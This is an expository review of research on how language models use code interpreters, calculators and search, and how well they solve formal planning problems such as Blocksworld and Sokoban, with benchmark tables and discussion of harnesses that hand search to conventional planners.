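Lin and Xu's second argument, about the number of tokens a method takes, applies better to arithmetic. A Python loop that checks every whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 takes a few dozen tokens, and almost the same loop works for a billion numbers. A model working in text has to write down every check. At ten tokens per check, the first million numbers take 10 million tokens, ten times a context window of a million. In Lin and Xu's experiments the limit was 16,384 tokens, enough for about 1,600 checks. For any such limit, the written checks no longer fit once the problem is large enough, but the program still does.

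The argument holds only if the program finishes in reasonable time and prints a short result, because its output also counts towards the budget. It also holds only if the model has to use this method. A model can add up the numbers from 1 to a million without a loop by taking half of 1,000,000 × 1,000,001, which is 500,000,500,000. Lin and Xu treat the formula as a different strategy, so their theorem limits the methods a model can carry out in text, but not always the answers it can find.

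### Does the reach grow in practice?

Lin and Xu gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B a Python interpreter and trained it with reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. When k is large, pass@k shows which problems a model can solve at all, though a user would still need a way to recognise the correct attempt. AIME is a selective American competition, and Omni-MATH-512 is a set of 512 hard olympiad problems.

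| Attempts (k) | AIME 2025, text only | AIME 2025, with Python | Omni-MATH-512, text only | Omni-MATH-512, with Python |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| 16 | 76.1% | 91.2% | 55.7% | 72.3% |
| 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap at 256 attempts is three problems. The olympiad problems are better evidence. The model with Python solved 15.4% of them that the text-only model never solved in 256 attempts, and missed 1.8% that the text-only model solved.

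The text-only scores appear to come from the original Qwen3-8B, so some of the gap may be due to the extra training. Lin and Xu also trained a version without tools, which would have been a fairer comparison. But training is less likely to explain the gap at 256 attempts than at one, because in earlier work they cite, text-only reinforcement learning improved the first attempt, but the original model overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew.

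In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training, with and without an interpreter, to separate the effects of training and the interpreter. Working with code gave much higher pass@k than working in text. With many attempts, the untrained model with an interpreter did best. The interpreter therefore seems to let the model find new solutions, while training makes it find some of them more often and others less often.

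The trained model did much worse without the interpreter. Removing tools that a model has learned to depend on can therefore exaggerate how much they add.

### Is it only calculation?

Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each olympiad problem by how directly a standard algorithm would solve it. Python helped most on problems with high ratings. Even on the most abstract problems, it raised the share solved within 256 attempts by about 9 percentage points.

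One problem is about polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of length b whose corners all lie on a circle of radius a + b. It asks for how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, such a polygon exists. Qwen first reduced the geometry to a single equation with x = a / (a + b):

m × arcsin(x/2) + n × arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model then wrote a program that looked for a solution to this equation for each of the 10,000 pairs and found 940. On another problem, the model used short programs to test a guess numerically before it tried to prove it.

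Bai and colleagues found large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but hardly any in geometry, even after training. In the polygon problem, Python did the search only after the model had found the right equation. Finding that equation is most of the difficulty in many geometry problems, which may explain why Python helped so little there.

### How does a model learn when to call?

Access to a tool can make a model worse if it hasn't been trained to use it. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 test fell from 51.9% to 18.0% when it was given a code interpreter. After reinforcement learning with the interpreter, it scored 86.0%. The training problems were all mathematical, but the model's average score on three tests of science and general reasoning also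 rose, from 44.7% without tools to 53.2%. The study didn't compare it with a model trained for as long without tools, so some of these gains may come from better general reasoning.

In this kind of training, the model writes a group of responses to each problem, some with tool calls and some without, and software checks the final answers. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, calculates an advantage for each response from its reward R:

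A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the model more likely to write responses with a positive advantage. If responses that run code are right more often on some kind of problem, the model learns to run code on those problems without anyone having to mark where a call belongs.

Training a model to use tools can collapse, partly because the responses include tool output, which the model didn't write and to which it may assign a very low probability. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* that collapse became much less likely when they ignored this output in adjusting the weights, as developers do in fine-tuning. A fixed limit on tool calls can also lead the model to write nearly the same response every time. Bai and colleagues raised the limit from two to four during training to keep the responses varied.

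Rewarding a model for using a tool in a particular way can also backfire. Lin and Xu wanted the model to run code earlier, so they adjusted the reward for correct answers according to when the first code appeared. Suppose four correct responses receive adjusted rewards of 1.03, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.97. Subtracting the mean of 1 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.022 gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Subtracting the mean removes the reward for being correct, so training discourages two correct responses because their code came late. An adjustment a hundred times smaller would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

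Lin and Xu fixed this by calculating the advantage from correctness alone, then adding an adjustment for timing, capped so that it couldn't turn a positive advantage negative. The model then made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3. Calling earlier and more often didn't change its accuracy on AIME 2025.

Reasoning models that learned to work in text tend to use tools inefficiently. DeepSeek-R1 ran code on about half of 100 problems when Li and colleagues asked it to, and on 90% when they also inserted a sentence about using Python at the start of its reasoning. Even then, it often did a calculation in text first and used Python only to check it, or rechecked Python's correct result in text. They wrote corrective hints into 30 solutions at the points where this happened. They then trained a model with 32 billion weights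 on these examples, and afterward on its own successful solutions that avoided this repeated work. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 77.5% to 81.3%, and it used about 30% fewer tokens.

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues looked for the habits that distinguish good reasoning with code. On a set of symbolic puzzles, Qwen3-8B scored 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.3%. Qwen3 went back and revised a failed approach in 44% of its responses, while the other two did so in less than 10%. It also checked intermediate results and worked backwards from the goal more often. These habits may be a result of Qwen3's greater ability rather than a cause of it, so the researchers tried teaching them with examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.5% on three mathematics tests with the examples and 44.7% without them. Qwen3-8B did worse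 with the examples, averaging 65.6% compared with 74.0% without them. They may have disrupted habits the model already had, because they helped a version of Qwen3-8B that had not yet gone through its later training.

### What do tools add to the strongest models?

Developers' published scores often don't show what tools add to a model's abilities. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* includes a table with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects. Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, both "with tools". The table doesn't name the tools or give scores without them, so readers can't tell how much the tools contributed.

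Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared GPT-5.5 and six open models with and without tools. One task was to describe 500 people, places and other things mentioned in real chat logs, with or without web search. Another language model rated the descriptions from 0 to 1.

| Model | No search | Search every time | Model decides | How often it chose to search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
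| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% |

Search helped the weaker models a lot but added almost nothing to the average score of GPT-5.5, which presumably knew most of the facts already. With search, its score rose on some questions and fell on others. Taking the better of its two answers to each question, one with search and one without, would give a score of 0.94. Some of that improvement would come from chance, because its answers vary from run to run and the better of two attempts scores higher even if search does nothing.

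These results come from one factual task and don't show how much an interpreter helps a frontier model square a 40-digit number.

### Where does delegation fail?

A program can run normally and still do the wrong calculation, like the one that left out a year's interest. Chen and colleagues give a chemistry example that shows how easily this could happen. The question gives three gas pressures in torr and an equilibrium constant of 0.060, without units, and asks for the pressure of nitric oxide at equilibrium. The model's code uses the pressures in torr and gets about 37 torr. If the constant is meant for pressures in atmospheres, as is common, the answer is about 265 torr. Substituting 37 back into the formula would not reveal the mistake, because the formula does give 0.060 when all the pressures are in torr.

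A model's code can run without error and its answer can still be wrong. Bai and colleagues examined 960 responses to AIME problems, of which 615 were wrong. In 36% of the wrong ones, all the code had run without error. By their figures, responses were correct about 49% of the time when all the code ran, compared with 26% when any of it failed. They attribute the wrong answers with working code to flawed logic in the code, but the count doesn't show whether the errors came from the code or from the reasoning around it.

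A model may also fail to call a tool it needs. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems. Each model first tried every problem ten times without a calculator. If it got even one attempt wrong, the researchers counted it as needing the calculator for that problem. They then offered the calculator and recorded whether the model used it.

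| Model | Calculator needed but not used (% of problems where needed) | Calculator used but not needed (% of problems where not needed) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75 | 31 |

Three of the four models did not use the calculator on most of the problems where they needed it. A model that is right nine times out of ten without the calculator still counts as needing it, so not every missed call leads to a wrong answer. These models are also far smaller than the leading ones.

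Cheng and colleagues could often predict from a model's internal state whether it needed the calculator. Most mismatches between needing the calculator and calling it arose because the model didn't act on this signal. Sometimes a model announces a call without making it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), an instruction to reason before acting reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model described its intended calls but never wrote a valid request.

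Needless calls add cost and delay, and their frequency varies widely, as the table suggests. Telling a model to make fewer calls is a poor remedy because it also suppresses calls on hard tasks that need them, as *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* found. Training can reduce needless calls more selectively. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) rewarded models that answer questions about images for making only the calls that supply necessary evidence. Calls that fetched the same evidence again fell from 13.5% of the total to 1.0%, although the model still often chose the wrong tool.

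A needless calculation does little harm, but a needless search can return something misleading, which the model may accept. Wu and colleagues found 150 cases in which GPT-OSS-120B gave a very good description without searching. With search, 48 of those descriptions got worse. None of these studies directly measured how often a model accepts a wrong result from code, but Bai and colleagues suspect that models tend to trust any program that runs. Training a model to stop rechecking Python's arithmetic could strengthen this tendency, so Li and colleagues discouraged only that rechecking and kept the model's checks on the logic of its code.

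A simple formula shows how these failures affect exact arithmetic. If a model calls the interpreter with probability c, writes the right calculation with probability f, and is right without help with probability u, its accuracy is roughly

c × f + (1 − c) × u

Suppose a model never multiplies very long numbers correctly on its own, but copies them into code correctly 99% of the time. If it calls the tool as rarely as Llama 3.1 8B did when it needed help, it will get about 26% of the products right. A harness that forces the call raises this to 99%. Forcing the call helps less with word problems, because the model must also choose the right calculation. If it does so only 80% of the time, it will get about 80% of the answers right, however long the numbers are.

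## Can language models plan by reasoning alone?

Before a model can pass a calculation to a program, it has to decide what to calculate and in what order. Larger tasks require many such decisions, and an early one can make a later step impossible. Researchers study this planning ability with problems that state all their rules and let software check every step of an answer.

### What is a planning problem?

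A planning problem specifies which situations can occur, which actions are available, where the problem starts and what counts as success. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write this as

Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The function γ gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state, and is undefined if the action is impossible there. The problem starts in state s₀, and G is the set of states that meet the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action is possible in the state where it is taken and the final state is in G.

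Listing all the states would take too long for most problems. Researchers instead describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and its effects. They usually write these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which conventional planners can read. In Blocksworld, one of the oldest planning problems, a hand moves one block at a time using four actions.

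| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y with nothing on it; the hand is empty | The hand holds x; nothing is on y |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x; nothing is on y | x is on y; the hand is empty |

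Suppose that block C is on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A solver that completes either part of the goal first will have to undo it, even though the two parts look independent. To put A on B first, the solver moves C to the table and stacks A on B, which takes four actions. It then can't move B onto C until it takes A off again. Putting B on C first takes only two actions, but it leaves A at the bottom of a tower of three, because C is still on A. Either way, the solver needs ten actions in total. The shorter plan begins by putting C on the table, although the goal doesn't mention the table.

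Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements and ten blocks in about 59 million. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up still always gives a valid plan, with at most four actions per block. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and no known method stays fast on every large problem. A model that gives a valid plan for a hundred blocks has therefore kept track of them accurately, but it may have done very little searching.

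### From PlanBench to the models of 2026

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues created PlanBench, a set of planning tests, when GPT-4 was new. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recount that the models of that period wrote plans that looked plausible but often failed when software checked them. The 12 per cent success rate that Newport cited for GPT-4 comes from a companion study by Valmeekam's group.

Models did even worse when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects. Replacing "stack" with a meaningless word while keeping its preconditions and effects leaves the problem logically the same, and a conventional planner finds the same solution. But a model can no longer draw on what it has learned about how Blocksworld solutions usually look. The sharp drop in performance was therefore good evidence that models relied heavily on familiar wording.

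Models without long reasoning remained weak at writing formal plans. In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025), the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave a valid plan in only 16.87% of 160 cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better on PlanBench but was still unreliable on larger and disguised problems. It also did poorly at Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of about 10 to 12% for o1-preview.

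By late 2025, the best models could compete with a conventional planner. For *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems of the kinds and sizes used in a 2023 planning competition, most of them much larger than PlanBench's. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers gave LAMA, a conventional planner, 30 minutes per problem on one processor core.

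| Problem type (45 of each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names disguised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: carry lift passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: collect samples and images | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: collect tools and tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 |
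| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total** | **204** | **205** | **152** |

The totals are equal, but the results differ widely by problem type. GPT-5's advantage comes entirely from the sandwich and spanner problems, where it solved 50 more than LAMA. LAMA did better on five of the other six types. It also used far less computing power.

GPT-5 could still plan when the names were random strings, though it solved about a quarter fewer problems. GPT-4.1, a model without long reasoning that OpenAI released four months before GPT-5, solved 20 problems with ordinary names and none with random ones. In a later version of the paper, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa and colleagues added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It solved 245 problems with ordinary names and 231 with random ones, while the best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234.

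### What do the record plans show?

Corrêa and colleagues report that language models wrote several valid plans of more than 500 steps, which is remarkable because one impossible action makes the whole plan invalid. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports larger figures from the same study, saying that the models solved Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and wrote valid plans of up to 1,194 steps. In the original table, however, those figures are the size of the largest problem in the test set and the length of the longest Blocksworld plan that the planner LAMA found.

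Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan as well as a valid one. Their problems start with many towers and ask for certain blocks to be stacked together. Except in one variant, no two of these blocks start in the same tower, which makes the length of the shortest plan easy to calculate:

C = Σ 2d(b) + 2(n − 1)

Here n is the number of blocks in the goal, and d(b) is the number of blocks on top of block b at the start. Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions, and putting each goal block except the lowest in place takes two more. In one problem with 50 blocks, the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

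| What grows from problem to problem | Problems | Shortest plan found by Gemini 3 Pro | Same, with the problem rewritten as an abstract graph | Any valid plan found by LAMA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Height, number of towers and number of goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 14 | 7 |
| Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Height of the towers | 48 | 13 | 14 | 2 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that models match the optimum "with near-perfect precision" is true of only some of the problems they solved. Gemini found the shortest plan for fewer than a third of the problems in the second and third rows. In the first row, it solved the 15 easiest problems perfectly, with plans of 22 to 422 steps, but only one of the remaining 18.

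The planner LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem, which makes Gemini's results against it less impressive. The problems also suit a solver that exploits their structure, since it can clear each goal block separately without searching through combinations. In the variant with two goal blocks per tower, Gemini found a valid plan for 18 of 50 problems and the shortest plan for only five. With eight and ten towers, LAMA's plans were shorter than Gemini's.

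These results still refute Newport's forecast that neither larger models nor different training would fix GPT-4's failures at small puzzles. Language models without an outside planner now solve much larger problems, and they solve moderately sized ones dependably. Companies don't publish the full design of these models, but nothing suggests that they contain a separate planning program.

### Why do models fail in an empty corridor?

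Monti and colleagues reduced Sokoban to a corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and one box between them. The only solution is to keep moving in one direction until the box reaches the goal. The team tested DeepSeek-R1 and two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b, on corridors of 5 to 100 squares in four orientations.

Accuracy dropped quickly once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. The models failed almost completely on the longest corridors, where they often repeated the same step or piece of reasoning until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. GPT-5-mini unexpectedly did better at a length of around 50, which the researchers suspect is due to memorisation.

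Monti and colleagues' own analysis points to a more basic problem, counting, than the "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity" they suggest. A corridor offers no real choices, so the difficulty is counting a long row of identical characters. Most errors were wrong counts, which compound as the corridor gets longer, though some answers also moved the player through the box. In Blocksworld, by contrast, every block has its own name, and the text states which block is on which. This could help explain why Gemini 3 Pro can write a correct plan with hundreds of Blocksworld actions while other models fail to move 40 squares in a straight line. The tests also used different models, including GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.

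### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about long plans began with a paper from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles that could be made gradually larger: the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a puzzle about swapping red and blue checkers, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

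One study compared how well reasoning models and versions that don't reason before answering (DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek V3, for example) solved puzzles, and checked every move with a simulator. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped with medium-sized puzzles. On larger ones, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero.

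Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that carry over to larger planning tasks.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. The reply's clearest point is that models got a zero for not solving River Crossing puzzles that were impossible. The Apple team used a boat for three with the larger groups. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross with a boat for k people only if k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1, so no puzzle with six or more pairs could be solved.

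Lawsen's second argument is about the length of the answer. Solving a Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about ten tokens to write.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 81,910 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore rules out 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. An earlier version of the reply put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen dropped this assumption after readers pointed out that it was false. The revised reply argues that models stop early by choice, quoting one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

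Output limits probably don't explain the failures at eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, more than ten times what the list of moves needs, and reported that the token limit was not the main constraint.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could state the algorithm, which appears in many programming textbooks. But the Apple team had tested whether models could carry it out, and a person who can write a program for long division may still make mistakes when dividing by hand.

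Errors that compound, as they do in long calculations, could also cause the collapse without any sudden loss of ability. With 99% accuracy per move, a model would complete the 255 moves for eight disks without a mistake only about 8% of the time.

The Apple result holds in a narrower form. The reasoning models of early 2025 failed at long but simple procedures well before they ran out of room for their output, and they also failed at some short puzzles. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models mostly fail at River Crossing from three pairs onward, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. Impossible puzzles and long answers can't explain failures on a puzzle that short.

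The claim that such models have a general limit has held up less well, since GPT-5 and its competitors have written valid plans of more than 500 steps. The drop in reasoning near the point of collapse may not be general either, because Monti and colleagues found that models kept writing more as Sokoban corridor problems got longer.

### One planning ability or two?

A single score for planning may hide different abilities. ACPBench-Hard, a test set by Harsha Kokel and colleagues, has 1,040 open-ended questions of eight types about planning problems. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave these questions to open models with up to 27 billion weights under three conditions: answering directly, writing a chain of thought, and working in a harness with scratchpad files for recording states to explore, states already visited, dead ends and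 possible answers.

The researchers then looked for the simplest statistical model that explained which questions each language model got right. The best had two abilities, both of which a question may require:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns each difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, into a probability. If the differences are 2 and −2, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, and the chance of a correct answer is their product, about 10%. Doubling the first difference raises this only to 12%, because strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

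Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning. It covers questions about single steps, such as how an action changes the state. They call the second structural enumeration. It covers questions about everything that could happen, such as whether a certain state is reachable, or which facts are landmarks, meaning that they must become true at some point in every valid plan. In the example with A, B and C, one landmark is that nothing is on A, because the hand can't pick A up while something is on it.

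Larger models and chains of thought improved operational reasoning but had little effect on structural enumeration. The scratchpad files gave higher overall accuracy than a chain of thought for only one of eight models. The evidence that there are exactly two abilities is weaker, since a statistical model with two abilities correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out results, compared with 84.7% for a model with one.

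The researchers also gave Qwen3.5-27B complete and correct information about the reachable states, to see whether producing this information was what held it back.

| Question about | Chain of thought | With information about reachable states |
|---|---:|---:|
| Effects of an action | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Validity of a plan | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Reachable states | 56.9% | 70.0% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 52.3% |
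| Actions that can ever become possible | 6.9% | 10.0% |

The information clearly helped with reachable states but barely helped with the other two structural tasks. So listing states is only part of the difficulty, and the second ability may be a mixture of several. The study didn't include any leading commercial models, which may not have the same weakness.

Problems with no solution also require reasoning about everything that could happen, because a solver has to rule out every possible plan, and models do badly at these too. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite a finding that o1-preview recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. They tested four models on 50 tasks. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks, but models recognised an unsolvable one in fewer than 10% of attempts. At least one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and already old at the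 time of the study.

The same models did worse when they acted one step at a time in a simulator, where an impossible action ended the attempt. The best result was 40%. The simulator didn't make the tasks harder, because the models could have asked for the task description, written a complete plan and then carried it out. They usually acted without first checking the current state.

### Do models plan before they write?

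Some planning does take place inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also studied how it writes rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, activity in the network already represented the words "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for that word, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The model had therefore chosen the last word in advance, and this choice shaped the words before it.

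This shows that a language model can look beyond the next word, but making a plan with many actions is much harder. The model looked only one line ahead, and the rhyme left it few suitable words. It also didn't have to track how each step changed what was possible next, which even the problem with three blocks requires.

To look for information about planning inside Qwen3.5 models, Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether a proposed answer was correct. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own judgments were right 50% of the time. For questions about the effects of an action, the classifier was right 88% of the time. The models thus contain useful information that doesn't always affect their answers, but this information concerns whether a single answer is right and isn't evidence that the models have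 formed a complete plan.

Long plans seem to depend on written reasoning. Bohnet and colleagues found that when Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at Blocksworld, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. At that rate, a 500-step plan would take about 23,500 tokens. The steady rate would be hard to explain if the model had worked out the whole plan before it started writing.

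## When does adding a search procedure or a planner help?

A reasoning model proposes steps, checks them and backtracks within one chain of thought. A harness can give part of this work to conventional software, which counts accurately and keeps a record of what it has already tried. The benefit depends on how well the model does alone and on whether anything can reliably recognise a good step or plan.

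### Searching over partial solutions

Tree of Thoughts, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2023, solves a problem by searching a tree of partial solutions. The model proposes several first steps and rates the partial solution each one produces. The harness then either has the model extend the most promising ones or follows a single branch until it looks hopeless and returns to an earlier point.

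Suppose the task is to make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 12, using each number once. One solution starts by dividing 5 by 2, which leaves 2.5, 3 and 12. Then 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and 12 / 0.5 = 24. A model may give the first step a low rating because fractions rarely help in such puzzles, and the harness would then drop the branch that contains the answer.

Monte Carlo tree search relies less on early ratings because it follows branches further before judging them. Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PlanU*, describe four phases, which the search repeats many times:

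1. Selection: starting from the initial state, the search follows the action with the highest score at each point until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds a new state to the tree.
3. Simulation: it continues from there to the end of the task, or to a step limit, and receives a reward.
4. Back-propagation: it uses the reward to update the value of every action along the path.

The usual score for an action is

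Q + c × √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the action's average reward so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has visited the state, and c determines how strongly the search favours rarely tried actions. With c = 1, an action that averaged 0.6 over ten tries scores 1.10 and one that averaged 0.5 over two tries scores 1.61, so the search tries the second action next.

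The search also depends on predicting what each action leads to. RAP, another method from 2023, has the language model predict the next state several times and uses the most frequent prediction. This fails when outcomes are uncertain. In an example from Deng and colleagues, stock A always pays 0.9, while stock B pays 1 with 60% probability and otherwise nothing. RAP chooses B because its most frequent outcome is 1, although it pays only 0.6 on average. PlanU instead keeps a distribution of the returns for each action and learns to choose A.

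Deng and colleagues also tested these methods on Blocksworld problems in which each action had a 20% chance of failing. The table shows the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Fewest steps needed | Chain of thought | Tree of Thoughts | RAP | PlanU |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 35.1% | 45.9% | 94.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 23.7% | 26.3% | 55.3% | 84.2% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 13.1% | 25.5% | 52.4% |
| 8 | 1.4% | 5.6% | 17.5% | 23.8% |

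Tree of Thoughts did only slightly better than a chain of thought on most of these problems. PlanU did much better but still failed on three quarters of the eight-step problems. Leading models now write far longer plans without any search. On 45 travel-planning tasks with random delays, PlanU satisfied 22.2% of the constraints, compared with 8.9% for LATS, the best earlier search method in the comparison, and 2.2% for a chain of thought. PlanU also completed five of ten shopping tasks, while LATS completed three.

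PlanU gets the result of each action from the environment while it searches, so it needs a place where it can try an action and start again if it fails. It can do this in a simulated kitchen but not in an airline's booking system.

### Testing complete plans

In LLM-Modulo, a framework that Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model writes a complete plan and verifiers check it step by step. They report any mistake, such as an attempt in step 7 to lift a block that has another on top. The harness passes these reports to the model, which writes a new plan, and the loop continues until a plan passes or the budget runs out.

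A sound verifier never accepts an invalid plan, so a plan that passes is valid even if the model is a poor planner. But the model still has to propose a valid one. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of being valid, ten attempts would produce at least one valid plan 97% of the time. At 1% per attempt, that falls to less than 10%. Good error reports should improve these odds, because the model can correct its last plan instead of starting again.

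A language model that checks its own plans can't provide the guarantee that a sound external verifier does. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite earlier work in which sound external verifiers improved plans. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites two studies in which language models struggled to correct their own plans.

### Handing the search to a planner

The model can also leave the search entirely to a conventional planner and only describe the problem in the planning language PDDL. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested a harness of this kind, first posted in December 2025 and later updated with newer models. It works in five steps:

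1. The model reads the request and lists the objects, goals and constraints in a structured format.
2. It writes two PDDL descriptions, one of the available actions and one of the starting state and goal.
3. A planner, such as Fast Downward, searches for a plan.
4. The model reads the error messages from the planner and a separate validator, and chooses a repair, such as correcting the syntax or looking for a missing constraint. The harness allows up to four rounds.
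5. The model translates the finished plan into ordinary language.

Suppose a user wants to deliver six parcels with a van that holds four. The model might describe loading like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?parcel ?place)
  :precondition (and (at ?parcel ?place) (van-at ?place))
  :effect (and (in-van ?parcel) (not (at ?parcel ?place))))
```

Loading requires the parcel and the van to be in the same place, and afterwards the parcel is in the van. The model has left out the limit of four, so the planner can load all six parcels and make a single trip. The validator will accept this plan because it checks the plan against the same description. A sound planner guarantees only that its plan is valid for the problem it was given.

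A mistake in form is easier to catch. If the model had written the van's capacity as a number, Fast Downward might have rejected the description, because La Malfa and colleagues allow only a simpler version of PDDL. The model could then replace the number with four slots that are each free or occupied. Their harness can also use a language model to check the description against the user's request for missing constraints, but that model may overlook the same limit.

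The planner raised success rates on four sets of PlanBench problems for three of the four models. The table gives each model's average.

| Model | Unaided | With a planner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 97.8% |

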